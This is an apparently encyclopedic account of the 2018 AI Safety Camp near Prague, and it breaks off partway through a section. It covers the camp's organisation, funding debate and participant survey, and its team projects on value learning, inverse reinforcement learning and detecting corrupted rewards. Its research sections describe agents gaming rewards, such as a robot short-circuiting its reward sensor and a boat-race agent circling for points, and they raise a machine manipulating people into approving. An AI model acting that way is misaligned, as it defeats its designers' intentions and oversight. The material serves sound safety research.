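# The second AI Safety Camp (Prague, October 2018)

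## How the camp was organised and what happened there

The second AI Safety Camp (AISC2) was a free, volunteer-run research programme for people who wanted to start working on AI safety. Participants formed small teams, prepared online for about seven weeks, and then spent ten days working together at a retreat in the Czech Republic, from 4 to 14 October 2018. The camp's records list eight teams with 26 members. It is called the "Prague camp" because the organisers advertised it as being in Prague, but the retreat was in a village some way south of the city.

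Much of the teams' research was on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Some of it used reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a program that acts in some environment) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function sets the reward by giving each situation or action a number. Writing a good reward function is hard. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a point for every piece of rubbish it picks up could raise its score by emptying the bin onto the floor and picking the rubbish up again. One proposed way around this is value learning, in which the system infers what people want, for instance from how they behave, so the designers don't have to write it all down.

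### The first camp and the handover

The idea came from Linda Linsefors, who in 2017 was looking for people to do AI safety research with. That November she asked around at a London conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. She left with a vague plan to rent a venue, invite people and try to do research together. Tom McGrath overheard her talking about it and joined, and Remmelt Ellen, Nandi Schoots and David Kristoffersson joined soon after.

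The founders reasoned that AI safety had plenty of willing beginners but very few experts with time to train them, so the beginners would have to teach each other, with occasional advice from experts. The founders' project proposal, *AI Safety Research Camp*, describes an imagined success in which a team builds a code repository during the online weeks, meets an engineer at the AI company DeepMind through an adviser, turns its findings into a draft paper at the camp, and has the paper accepted by a workshop at a major machine-learning conference.

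The first camp took place in Gran Canaria in April 2018. The organisers had planned a small pilot in a flat for twelve, followed by a full camp in July. But 32 people applied, most of them good candidates, so the organisers booked a whole hostel and lost three months of planning time. They accepted 25 people, four of whom could not come. Five teams prepared online for about six weeks and then worked together for ten days. The camp cost €11,572, or about €550 per participant, excluding some items the organisers paid for themselves.

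After the first camp, the organisers named two things to improve, and both were problems again in Prague. The first was how teams were formed, because the organisers had tried to choose people, topics and teams all at once. They also advised later camps to keep teams to four people, because a team of five had split in two. The second was outside advice, because senior researchers answered slowly and it was already late to start looking for an adviser by the time a team knew its topic.

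Most of the first camp's organisers were exhausted and did not want to run another soon. Some of its participants took over, together with the Czech Association for Effective Altruism, which had started in 2016, when similar local groups were forming in university towns around the world. Jan Kulveit organised the association, which ran meetups, lectures and several projects on AI safety and applied rationality. Johannes Heidecke has the clearest claim to have led the Prague camp. He called himself its main organiser in a grant application the following spring, excerpted in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) report on its grants.

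The same association also ran the Human-aligned AI Summer School in Prague that August. The two events are easy to confuse because they shared many organisers and participants. The school was a conventional academic summer school, with talks by researchers such as Daniel Filan, Abram Demski and Victoria Krakovna. One attendee counted about fifteen hours of talks, and participants had little time for their own research. Teams at the camp spent nearly all their time on their own projects, without teachers, lectures by senior researchers or university backing.

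### Who paid, and who should have

When the organisers announced the Prague camp, which was free to attend, they planned to fund it with money left over from the Gran Canaria camp, a donation that Greg Colbourn was willing to make, and a grant they had just applied for from EA Grants, a funding programme of the Centre for Effective Altruism. The first camp's listed donors, including Colbourn, had given €13,614 in total, of which probably about €2,000 was left after its costs. If all the other funding fell through, the Czech association might have had to cover a deficit.

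It is unclear whether the EA Grants application succeeded, or what the Prague camp's final cost was. The following spring, Nicole Ross of EA Grants considered supporting the next camp, then agreed to leave that grant to the Long-Term Future Fund. EA Grants therefore took the camps seriously as candidates for funding, but this does not show whether it funded the Prague camp.

The reader who had asked about the money was not happy with the answer. They liked research camps well enough, and compared this one to a camp on logic or on agent-based models, but they objected to using donations that people had given for reducing suffering. They argued that research has its own funders, such as the national research foundations of Belgium and Germany or the European Research Council, which deliberately looks for risky projects, and that the organisers should try those first. If donors were to pay,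 the reader wanted evidence that a camp like this was more likely to produce something outstanding than ordinary academic research, where an experienced investigator hires and guides junior people.

Ellen and another commenter replied that public money would take far longer to get, because officials would need a long explanation of why alignment was worth funding at all. The camp did not belong to an academic institution, so it had little standing with the people best able to judge it. Donors inside the movement had set aside tens of millions of dollars for alignment research and were short of people to give it to, but the largest of them, the foundation Open Philanthropy, was too big to deal with grants this small. One reply compared the camp to Bitcoin in 2011, arguing that the best returns are gone by the time there is good evidence that something is worth backing.

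None of this supplied the evidence. The point about application time was admittedly a guess, and nobody took up the critic's invitation to name good proposals that academic funders had turned down. Only one camp had taken place, and it had just finished, so there was hardly any evidence to give. The two sides also seem to have had different ideas of what the camp was meant to achieve. Late in the exchange, one of the camp's defenders said its purpose was to help new researchers enter the field. If so, it should be compared with other ways of spending several hundred euros on a beginner, rather than with the doctoral grant the critic had suggested, which costs far more. But the announcement also told applicants that the aim was to create and publish a paper, a long blog post or a code repository. Given that aim, the critic's question is fair, and it can be answered only by looking at what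 the teams produced.

### From applications to teams

The main source for what happened next is a feedback survey of 21 participants compiled by AISC, the camp's organisation. The survey has no edition number, but respondents write about getting to Prague and rate a venue at Loutí, a Czech village, which rules out the Gran Canaria camp. It measures participants' satisfaction, not the quality of the research. The organisers left out or softened some answers about difficult fellow participants to protect privacy, so the published version is probably milder than the original replies.

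| What participants rated (5 is best) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camp overall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 16 | 4.76 |
| Likelihood of recommending it | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 4.71 |
| Application process | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 13 | 4.57 |
| The retreat | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 12 | 4.48 |
| Their own team | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 14 | 4.43 |
| Team selection and formation | 0 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 3.95 |
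| Preparation phase | 0 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 3.33 |
| Generation of research topics | 1 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 3.19 |

The three lowest scores all belong to the weeks online, before the teams had met in person.

Applicants first had an interview or, in at least one case, filled in a written questionnaire. Most respondents remembered the interview as friendly and informative, but a few doubted that the organisers learned much from it. One was asked no technical questions, and another found the conversation too unstructured for comparing candidates. A third suggested a work test, because the interview had probably added nothing to what their CV already showed about their skills.

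Participants then proposed research topics in shared documents, discussed them on group video calls and voted. They liked this step least. The organisers announced some calls at short notice, several people did not understand what the calls were for or how the choice would work, and one found the atmosphere poor because everyone was a stranger. The more serious complaint was about the topics. One respondent wrote that many proposals described an interesting area without making clear what the group wanted to find out, and had avoided a couple of teams for that reason. This person wanted the organisers to require a research question before anyone chose a team, and to provide good examples. Another asked for a higher bar of "depth and concreteness" before the vote. By these accounts, some teams started without the "tightly-defined research projects" promised in the announcement.

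Vague topics led to awkward teams. One respondent said that their team had no common idea and consisted of the people whose preferences had not fitted anyone else's. Another thought that every team should include someone who had proposed its topic. Some participants changed teams after the first allocation, and one respondent recommended using an algorithm that would leave no two people wanting to swap places. Fourteen of the twenty who answered the question about team size thought four was ideal, as the first camp's organisers had also concluded. One of them reasoned that somebody was fairly likely to drop out.

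Some people dropped out. In one team, a member never arrived and another lost interest in the topic. One respondent praised a teammate for working hard "even when we effectively lost half our team". Another said the worst moment of the camp was when a team member decided to abandon the project, which was more awkward because the two shared a room. The comments are anonymous, so it is hard to tell how many teams this affected, and some may describe the same case.

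Ten of the 21 thought the preparation phase was too light, and only two thought it was too heavy. Members travelled or moved house, and the teams became poorly coordinated. One person found it hard to do mathematics over the internet. Several wanted the organisers to push more, with fortnightly check-ins, small compulsory deliverables or a designated leader for each team. One said their team lost momentum as soon as it had formed because it was unclear who was responsible for keeping it going. Others blamed themselves, or had enjoyed being left alone.

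Outside guidance was uneven. One team was delighted with the detailed feedback it had from three advisers. But the interview had led one respondent to expect more support from senior researchers than they gave, and another would have liked tips on whom to contact. Someone working on AI strategy, meaning the political and social side of the field, found it especially hard to get advice. The first camp's organisers had expected guidance to improve in Prague because planning began earlier, and for some teams it evidently did.

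### Ten days at Loutí

Loutí is one of five small settlements in the municipality of Rabyně, on the shore of the Slapy Reservoir, roughly 30 kilometres south of the centre of Prague. It had 46 inhabitants at the 2021 census, so it cannot have had many buildings suitable for the camp. The respondents do not name the one they stayed in, but it was very likely Ekocentrum Loutí, an environmental education centre. Firmy.cz's *List of businesses*, a Czech directory, lists the centre with 42 beds. One respondent mentions having to adjust to eating all vegan, and the Loutí Eco-Centre's *Information for participants of the Summer School 2023* (2023), a sheet of house rules for a later event, includes vegetarian and vegan food among the centre's principles.

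The timetable seems to have followed the one from Gran Canaria. There the teams arrived on the first day, worked for two days, presented their research ideas on the fourth and had the rest of that day off. They then worked for two more days, had a full day off, and worked for another three days, ending with final presentations. On the eleventh day they filled in the feedback form and left. The Prague camp began on Thursday 4 October, so the same plan would put the full day off on Wednesday the 10th. Comments from two respondents fit this timetable. One asked for a joint session on Thursday morning to get everyone back on track after the rest. The other described two very productive days and a first presentation, after which a feeling of being finished ruined their concentration.

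Besides the research, the camp included workshops on research productivity and the "big picture" of AI safety, one-to-one conversations, a puzzle hunt in the surrounding area and a night for working late. The organisers recommended a hike on the free day so strongly that one tired participant asked them to tone it down. Participants also organised their own activities, including contact improvisation. Fourteen of the 21 thought they had socialised about the right amount.

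Seventeen people answered a question about diminishing returns over the ten days, and their answers varied widely. Some found that returns fell after two, three or four days. Others got more productive every day and were sorry to stop, and a couple had a slump in the middle but recovered. Common complaints were lack of sleep, overheated bedrooms and the number of flies.

Survey respondents still praised the camp warmly. Asked for their best moment, one person named proving their team's theorem. Another remembered the team hugging when saliency maps, images that mark which parts of an input a model responds to, first appeared on their screen. A third had got a small program to run and gained confidence from it. One called the retreat "one of the most productive 10 days of my life". The location scored 4.86, the highest rating in the survey, and someone named Kristina received particular thanks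 for running operations.

Relations between participants are harder to judge. Oliver Habryka, who assessed Heidecke's later application for the Long-Term Future Fund, gathered from reviews of past camps that interpersonal conflict had "negatively affected many participants". The Prague ratings look better, with respondents giving their fellow participants an average of 4.43 and nobody giving less than a 3. But when asked, seven respondents described some trouble with another person, from a teammate who was often absent to one who left the respondent frustrated "for large periods of the camp", though two of them played it down. The organisers had already toned down some of these answers, so Habryka's worry seems reasonable, if perhaps a little strong for this camp.

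Participants expected more modest results than the founders' success story. One, explaining the camp to an imaginary friend, said the results would be "presentable, but not publishable", and that with a well-chosen project one would want to continue afterwards. Another thought good intentions would not be enough to keep a project going, and asked for an enforceable commitment to publish something soon after the camp.

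## Projects on human values and how machines could learn them

Four of the camp's eight teams worked on value learning. Two asked whether people have one set of preferences or several that conflict, and whether "human values" are stable enough for a machine to find. The other two worked on methods for learning values from behaviour, one in games and one with a software library for comparing them.

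### Liking, wanting and approving

Sabrina Kavanagh, Erin Linebarger and Nandi Schoots started from the fact that people are often in conflict with themselves. Someone on a diet may still enjoy sweets, and an addict may crave a drug that no longer gives any pleasure. A machine with only one source of evidence will misread such people. When asked what they want, they may lie, leave things out or not know, and a machine that relies only on their behavior may conclude that a dieter with little willpower prefers to eat as much sugar as possible.

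In a blog post, the team drew on research into the neuroscience of reward to distinguish three types of preference. Liking is experienced pleasure. Wanting is the impulse that makes someone pursue a thing. Approving is what people think they should do, especially when it fits their goals or self-image. The team found an example for each of the eight combinations. Many people like and approve of a hobby but can rarely bring themselves to do it, while a runner just short of the "runner's high" wants to run and approves of running without enjoying it. The team concluded that the three are independent, which is a little strong because they also thought that approving of something can make it more pleasant.

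Nobody can observe liking, approving or wanting directly, so the team proposed a proxy for each. A machine could measure liking through facial expressions, body language or questionnaires, and approving by asking people to rate each situation with a number. The team proposed inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) for wanting.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and produces behaviour, whereas IRL infers a reward function that explains an expert's demonstrations, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) describe it in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In a common version, the programmer describes each situation by a few features and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The algorithm guesses the weights, works out how an agent with that reward would behave, compares this with the demonstrations, and adjusts the weights until the two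 roughly agree. But behaviour alone rarely determines the reward function. For example, a reward of zero everywhere would explain any behaviour, since no action would be better than another. Most versions also assume that the expert acts more or less optimally, which is why the dieter is a problem for them.

The three scores must then be put on a common scale and combined. The team looked, mostly in economics, voting theory and constitutional law, for conditions that a good rule for combining them should meet, and used three of these conditions to compare rules. Order-preservation means that a situation that scores higher than another on liking, wanting and approving must also get the higher combined score. A veto lets approval, or some fixed set of values, overrule the rest. Inequality-aversion means keeping the three scores within a certain range of each other.

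The simplest rule uses one score and ignores the others. Wanting alone describes how people act, and approving alone describes how they think they should act. The team also suggested two rules that use all three scores, here called L, W and A:

- R2 = −(100 − L)² − (100 − W)² − (100 − A)², so a situation does better the closer its scores are to 100.
- R3 is the lowest of the three scores if that is below −5. Otherwise it is A if A is below 0, and the average of the three if not.

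The post applies these rules to Bob, who is on a diet but has a sweet tooth. The scores in this table are illustrative:

| Bob's situation | Liking | Wanting | Approving | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw sugar and ate it | 8 | 9 | −8 | −28,409 | −8 |
| Saw sugar and refused it | −3 | −6 | 6 | −30,681 | −6 |
| Never saw sugar | 0 | 0 | 3 | −29,409 | 1 |

Wanting alone picks eating the sugar, and so does R2. R3 picks never seeing it.

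The R2 result is odd because the team described the rule as inequality-averse, yet it picks the situation where Bob's scores are furthest apart. This happens because R2 uses a target of 100, and Bob's scores are all so far below it that the rule does little more than add them up. With a target of 10, the three totals would be −329, −441 and −249, and the situation where Bob never sees sugar would win. The result therefore depends heavily on the target, and the post does not justify choosing 100.

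Read literally, R3 does not meet all three conditions, though the team wrote that it does. Take a situation with scores of −4.8, −4.8 and 0.1, and another with −4.9, −4.9 and −0.1. The first is better on every count, but R3 ranks it lower, because it gives the first its average, about −3.17, and the second its approval score, −0.1. Adding ten-thirds to every average would fix this, because no average could then fall below zero. R3 also fails on inequality-aversion, which is harder to fix. Once a situation gets past both thresholds, R3 ignores how far apart the scores are, so (30, 0, 0) beats (9, 9, 9). The veto does work, although any of the three scores can trigger it by falling below −5. Bob's refusal does badly because he wants so much to give in, even though refusing is what he approves of most.

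These faults are in rules given as illustrations, and the team expected the right rule to vary from case to case. It suggested asking people how they would like their own preferences weighed, or trying a rule in a fairly harmless environment and changing it if necessary. A commenter raised the deeper problem that every preference eventually has to feed into a single decision, so the true combining rule could be very complicated and depend on things that cut across the three categories. No neat formula for L, W and A would then be right. Other readers proposed further categories, such as what people feel they deserve, or whatever makes a soldier obey an order without liking, wanting or approving of it.

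A machine can avoid much of this difficulty by using the three scores more modestly, as a check on its measurements. If liking, wanting and approving disagree, one of the measurements may be wrong, and the machine can ask the person. The team also argued that using several measures would lessen the effect of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide once someone optimises it. The team collected no data, and suggested a small questionnaire study as a sensible next step.

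### Minds made of competing parts

Jan Kulveit, Linda Linsefors and Alexey Turchin formed a team on the hidden assumptions behind the idea of human values. Kulveit and Turchin each wrote up their own views. It is uncertain how much the camp contributed to Kulveit's essay, *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018). Kulveit wrote that part of it "originated in the efforts" of the team, but according to a note in the camp's list of outputs, the essay probably does not stem much from work there, because he was busy with other things during the retreat. Both could be true if the team had its useful discussions online before the retreat.

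Kulveit's model begins with predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report and corrects itself when it is wrong. An extension called active inference adds that people can also remove a mismatch by changing the world to fit the prediction. Kulveit guessed that motivation comes from such mismatches. For example, a subsystem of the brain that tracks hunger would "predict" a state of being fed, and the mismatch with the person's actual state would create the need to eat. Other subsystems would track more complicated things, such as social status. All of them would have limited computing power, and they would compete and bargain with one another.

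If this is right, it is hard to separate what people want from what they believe. Someone whose inner model strongly predicts failure may act in ways that cause it, and an observer could mistake this for a wish to fail. A whole person also might not have a utility function, a single scale on which they rank all outcomes and aim as high as possible. Each subsystem might have one, but the person's behavior would be more like the outcome of a game between several players, which need not be the best outcome by any one standard.

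Kulveit worked out what this would mean for four approaches to alignment:

- A machine could learn from what people approve of, without asking them anything. Only the result of the inner bargaining would then count, and a very capable machine might manipulate people into approving.
- It could ask questions, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where a machine helps a person whose goals it has to discover. But different questions can give more power to different subsystems, so the machine could influence the answer by choosing what to ask.
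- It could model the whole mind, including the bargaining, perhaps with a large neural network trained on human data. Such a detailed model might be able to suffer. Giving it more computing power could also strengthen some subsystems more than others and change the outcome.
- Its designers could require only that it try to do what the person wants. The machine would then have to work out what that means. It might end up serving one part of the mind, and there may be several parts on which it could settle.

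In practice the first two can merge, because a machine can act to provoke a reaction. Kulveit also worried about proposals that deal only with the conscious, verbal part of the mind. That part spends much of its effort on social rules, so a machine that learned from it might serve society's norms better than it served the person.

The longest reply came from a commenter who agreed with Kulveit's broad conclusions but not with the reasoning behind them. The commenter argued that at least one version of active inference can reproduce the behaviour of a perfect utility maximiser, so the theory does not by itself make values harder to infer, and that standard decision theory already has a similar problem telling beliefs from desires. The commenter also doubted that people try to avoid surprise, since they are often curious and seek out new things. If the mind really were a set of agents, each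 with its own utility function, the commenter thought that would be good news, because a machine would only need a fair way to divide benefits among them.

Kulveit thought the commenter had misunderstood the model, and gave rough probabilities of 95% for predictive processing as an account of perception, 60% for active inference as a basic design principle of the brain, and 80% for the view of the mind as many agents. His boldest prediction was that people are biased towards proving their own models right, even when this harms them. The commenter replied that social animals have an obvious reason to do that, and suggested testing non-social animals.

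The commenter seems to have the stronger argument about the theory of the brain. But most of Kulveit's worries about alignment depend only on the claim that a person contains several parts with different aims. He said he was more confident in his proposed research questions than in the details of the model.

### Whether human values exist

Turchin went further and asked whether people have values that a machine could learn. Value learning, as he described it, assumes that each person has a finite, stable set of values that predicts their choices and is also morally good. In a long article begun at the camp, he disputed each of these assumptions. He argued that "human values" are a useful description of behaviour but may not exist in the brain. Similarly, a mountain with three summits can be counted as one mountain or three, depending on how closely one looks, and its physical features don't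 settle which count is right.

Some of Turchin's evidence comes from a 1973 social psychology experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, in which students at a theological seminary came across a man lying in their path as they went to give a sermon. About 10% of those in a hurry helped him, against 63% of those with time to spare. Turchin took this to show that situations drive behaviour more than values do. The experiment shows that a list of someone's values predicts little unless the circumstances are also known. But a student who cared about both punctuality and helping would also behave differently when late, so the result does not show that the values are missing or unstable.

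His argument about conflicting desires is stronger. Someone who badly wants a cake but wants just as much to keep to a diet will do nothing, and an observer who sees only the behaviour will notice neither desire. Turchin also pointed out that a person's words, private thoughts, emotions and actions can each suggest different values. Deciding which of them count is a moral judgement, which a machine cannot get from the data. He did not think it safe to extract values and scale them up. A fox in a henhouse kills all the chickens because it never evolved a reason to stop, and many human desires are harmless only because other desires, the body or society restrain them. He recommended using the idea of human values very cautiously or replacing it, and paying more attention to safety methods that do not rely on it, such as limiting what an AI system can do.

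One reader objected that alignment may not need anything so complete. The reader argued that almost everyone, almost all the time, does not want to be injured or to lose someone they love, and that a machine that respected only such uncontroversial preferences would prevent a great deal of harm. Turchin replied that nobody knows how to write a full and safe list of these preferences, which is why people had hoped machines could learn them.

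Another commenter had published a plan for building a utility function out of a person's partial preferences. Turchin was "impressed, but not convinced", because the result would depend on which theory of the mind the designers started from. He added that he might have no preference between tea and coffee until someone asked, and the wording of the question could then decide his answer. The commenter replied that general tastes would usually settle such cases, and asked whether either result would be "dramatically wrong". By that test, which seems fair, two slightly different accounts of a person may both be good enough for making tea, but perhaps not for the larger decisions that worried Turchin, such as whether people should upload their minds to computers.

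Turchin also started a survey of the field at the camp. *Literature Review*, by Turchin and Denkenberger, covers 22 writers on AI safety up to the beginning of 2019. It sorts theories of human values by how complex values are in each theory, and by whether they exist inside the brain or only in behaviour. It includes both Kulveit's model and the post on preference types.

Stuart Armstrong proved that behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish what people want from how well they pursue it, a result that bears directly on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Someone who keeps losing at chess may be trying to win but playing badly, or may be losing on purpose. Another researcher, Can Eren Sezener, had proposed choosing the simplest combination of goal and decision process that fits the behaviour, but Armstrong argued that simplicity does not identify the true goal either. A machine needs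 some further assumption about people, such as that regret is a sign of a real mistake.

Turchin and Denkenberger found several theories that were internally consistent but hard to reconcile. They concluded that human values are difficult to define and that the field needs a theory for choosing between theories. Disagreement among 22 people is only weak evidence for this, since some of the theories are about what values are and others are about what a machine should measure. The survey also includes Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of alignment and directly opposes Turchin's view. She argued that values are a natural concept that would apply to aliens as well as people, and compared them to the sun's centre of mass. Nobody can define it perfectly, because nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun, but astronomers can define it well enough for their purposes.

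### Learning values from games and demonstrations

In his essay, published after the camp, Kulveit asked for work on "inverse game theory", which means inferring what each person wants by watching people interact. Stanislav Böhm, Tomáš Gavenčiak, Torben Swoboda and Mikhail Yagudin had already chosen a closely related topic for their camp project, "Value learning in games".

Games are harder than the situations IRL usually deals with because a good move depends on what the other players will do. In matching pennies, for example, two players each choose heads or tails. If the choices match, the first player wins a point and the second loses one, and if they differ, the reverse happens. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, both choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. If the first player instead gets three points for matching on heads, and nothing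 else changes, the first player still chooses heads half the time in the new equilibrium, but the second chooses it only a third of the time. An observer who watched only the first player would miss the change in that player's preferences.

The team's write-up was a shared online document. The team's software was probably *Game Gym*, a set of game theory tools intended partly as "a base for robust value learning experiments". The software's description does not mention the camp, but Yagudin kept an early copy, which suggests the connection. *Game Gym* includes matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors, the prisoner's dilemma, two simple forms of poker, and Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes at the same time. It can compute approximate equilibrium strategies and measure how much a perfect opponent could gain against a given strategy. It can also estimate values that are a weighted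 sum of features the programmer already knows. The developers described it as under active development and were looking for contributors. They published plots of how strategies developed in three of the games, but the software's page gives no results for value learning.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, Johannes Heidecke, Max Daniel, Anton Osika and Sayan Sarkar worked on IRL Benchmark, software for comparing inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithms. Published algorithms were hard to compare, and researchers often did not release the demonstrations they had used. According to the software's documentation, nobody was really sure which methods were best. The team wanted a common set of test environments, demonstrations, algorithms and measures of success. It created the main documentation file on 22 October 2018, eight days after the retreat ended.

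The software ran experiments in two versions of FrozenLake, a standard test in which an agent has to cross a grid of slippery ice without falling into a hole. A script first generates expert demonstrations. The software gives these to the IRL algorithm but hides the true reward. The team's guide, *Extending the benchmark*, explains that the algorithm then trains an agent and improves its estimate of the reward over several rounds, and returns both. The experimenter can still look up the true reward to check the result.

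*irl-benchmark*, by Garriga-Alonso, Osika and colleagues, lists four algorithms. Two are forms of apprenticeship learning, which adds up how often the expert meets each feature and looks for an agent with matching totals. Many behaviours can give the same totals, so the third algorithm, maximum entropy IRL, picks the most random behaviour that matches. This makes the probability of a route proportional to e raised to the power of its total reward, so a slightly worse route is only slightly less likely, and an occasional mistake by the expert has little effect on the result. The fourth, maximum causal entropy IRL, also accounts for the fact that an agent cannot know in advance how chance events, such as slipping on the ice, will turn out. In 2022 Gleave and Toyer called it the most popular form of IRL.

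The team did not finish the benchmark. In the published documentation, the metrics heading has nothing under it, the section on adding an environment contains only a note to write the instructions, and no table compares the four algorithms. The team therefore left open which method was best. The problems that the other teams had raised also do not arise in FrozenLake, because its expert has a single known goal and no inner conflicts.

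Other researchers later built something close to what the team had planned. Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) released *imitation*, a library with three IRL algorithms that they had checked against earlier published results. Its automated tests covered 98% of the code.

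## Projects on faulty rewards, correctable agents, interpretability and policy

A well-chosen reward function is of little use if the agent receives the wrong reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues imagined a household robot that finds it can get the maximum reward by standing in the shower, because this short-circuits its reward sensor. They treated badly chosen rewards as the same kind of problem. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race. Jason Mancuso, Tomasz Kisielewski, David Lindner and Alok Singh spent the camp studying how an agent could detect such errors by itself.

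### Detecting corrupt rewards

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R over the states, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. In the corrupt-reward version, the agent observes a reward C(x) in each state x, which may differ from the true reward R(x). The designers want a high total of R, but the agent can learn only from C.

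Everitt and colleagues proved that no agent can solve this problem in general. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1. Every environment then has a mirror image in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent behaves identically in both, and its true total rewards in the two environments over t steps add up to t, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. The robot could leave the shower and bake cakes, but it can't rule out that the shower reward is genuine and the cake reward is corrupt.

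The agent therefore needs some assumption about what the errors look like. Limiting the number of corrupt states is not enough, because Everitt and colleagues showed that even an agent that reasons about corruption can then do almost as badly as possible. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assumed that true rewards change gradually from state to state, while corrupt ones stick out. Their definition uses a distance d(x, y) between states, which the designers must supply, and has three conditions:

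- At least one state is sound, meaning that its observed reward is the true one.
- The true rewards of any two states differ by no more than the distance between them: |R(x) − R(y)| ≤ d(x, y).
- With observed rewards in place of true ones, every corrupt state breaks this rule more badly against the sound states than any sound state breaks it against all states.

"More badly" can mean breaking the rule with more states, or breaking it by a larger total amount. The table shows this total amount for an invented corridor of five rooms, each one step from the next, where only room 2 is corrupt.

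| Room | True reward | Observed reward | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Rooms 1 and 2, for instance, are one step apart but their observed rewards differ by 6, which is 5 too many. The detection algorithm works as follows:

1. Measure each state's violation against all the others, and sort the states from worst to best.
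2. Take the next state on the list and measure its violation again, ignoring any states already marked as corrupt.
3. If the result is above zero, mark the state as corrupt and go back to step 2. If it is zero, stop.

Here the algorithm marks room 2 first. It then checks one of the rooms with a score of 5. That room's violation came entirely from room 2, so it is now zero and the algorithm stops. This always works under the three conditions, because the third puts every corrupt state ahead of every sound one and the second ensures that sound states have no violations among themselves.

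The method fails if the errors are not spiky. If room 2 showed 4 instead of 9, the value would break no rule and the algorithm would miss the error. If rooms 1, 2 and 3 all showed 9, the algorithm would first mark room 4, whose value is correct, and would never mark room 1. The boat's lagoon may be more like this second case, since a loop of rewarding positions does not have to contain a sudden jump.

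Once the agent has found the corrupt states, it can estimate their true rewards. Room 2 is one step from two sound rooms that each have reward 3, so its true reward must be between 2 and 4. In general, the lower bound lb(x) on the true reward of a state x is the largest value of R(y) − d(x, y) over all sound states y, and the upper bound ub(x) is the smallest value of R(y) + d(x, y) over the same states.

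These give a limit on regret, the true reward that an agent misses compared with the best policy, or rule for choosing actions. If the agent plans as if each state's reward equalled its upper bound, its expected regret is at most the expected sum of ub(x) − lb(x) over the states it visits. Sound states add nothing to this sum, and each visit to room 2 adds 2. Mancuso and colleagues wrote in the abstract that the paper fully characterises the regret bound, which overstates the result. They conceded in the text that the bound is "not particularly useful as a theoretical result", because it can grow as large as the gap between the best and worst possible total rewards. They thought it might help an agent choose which state to ask a human supervisor about.

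A stronger result holds under the further assumption that at least one optimal policy never enters a corrupt state. An agent that plans with the lower bounds then has no regret. These bounds never exceed the true rewards, and they equal the true rewards along that policy's route, so no worse route can look better than that one.

The team tested the method on two five-by-five grids. The agent starts in the bottom right corner, and the goal in the top left is worth 10. True rewards fall with distance from the goal, down to 6. In the first grid, *Corners*, the other two corners show 11 but are worth 6. The second, *OnTheWay*, has two more cells that falsely show 11, which the best route cannot avoid. All the agents used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

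| Grid | Agent | Average true reward | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Corners* | Ordinary, sees observed rewards | 48 | 5,421 |
| *Corners* | Ordinary, sees true rewards | 64 | 31,410 |
| *Corners* | With detection, sees observed rewards | 64 | 57,000 |
| *OnTheWay* | Ordinary, sees observed rewards | 48 | 4,194 |
| *OnTheWay* | Ordinary, sees true rewards | 64 | 45,310 |
| *OnTheWay* | With detection, sees observed rewards | 64 | 94,380 |

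The ordinary agent went straight to a false corner and stayed there. With detection, the agent learned the best route in both grids, though it needed about twice as many episodes as an agent that could see the true rewards. These episode counts are noisy, according to the paper.

The agent succeeds in *OnTheWay* even though the no-regret guarantee does not apply there, but the grid is an easier test than this suggests. Each of the two extra corrupt cells is next to a sound cell worth 9, so it must be worth at least 8. Under the paper's rule for setting rewards, its true value is exactly 8. (The paper's diagram shows 6, but then no route could earn the reported 64.) The lower bound equals the true reward in every corrupt cell of both grids, so an agent that finds the corruption can recover the rewards perfectly. A grid where the bounds did not determine the true rewards would have been a harder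 test.

The result depends largely on the distance function. Distances have to scale with the rewards, so if every reward doubles, every distance must double too. Counting steps works well in a grid. For a household robot, someone would have to decide how far "standing in the shower" is from "standing beside it", and anyone who could do this for every pair of states would already know a good deal about the true reward. The team named learning the distance from data as the priority for future work. The version used in the experiments also checks one route at a time, so it works only if corrupt states stand out on every route the agent might take.

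The team wrote in the acknowledgements that it did "a significant portion" of the work during the camp, but did not specify which parts. The survey respondent whose best moment was proving a theorem may have been on this team, in which case some of the mathematics was done at the retreat. The team presented the finished paper in 2019 at the AI Safety Workshop of IJCAI, a large AI conference.

The code is in *safe-grid-agents*, a library for training a chosen agent in a chosen gridworld with one command. Many of the environments come from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), where the agent sees a reward but a hidden performance function measures what the designers want. A companion package, *safe-grid-gym*, gives these environments a standard interface and adds some new environments. The library also has a section for agents that can consult a stronger agent and learn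 how likely each state is to be corrupt, an approach closer to that of Everitt and colleagues.

### Several goals with diminishing returns

Vegard Blindheim, Roland Pihlakas and Anton Osika, who was also on the IRL Benchmark team, started from Goodhart's law. For example, a school that wants better education may reward teachers for exam results. This may help at first, but teachers who care only about results will eventually drop everything that is not in the exam. Manheim argued in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020) that the nature of metrics makes some forms of the problem unavoidable.

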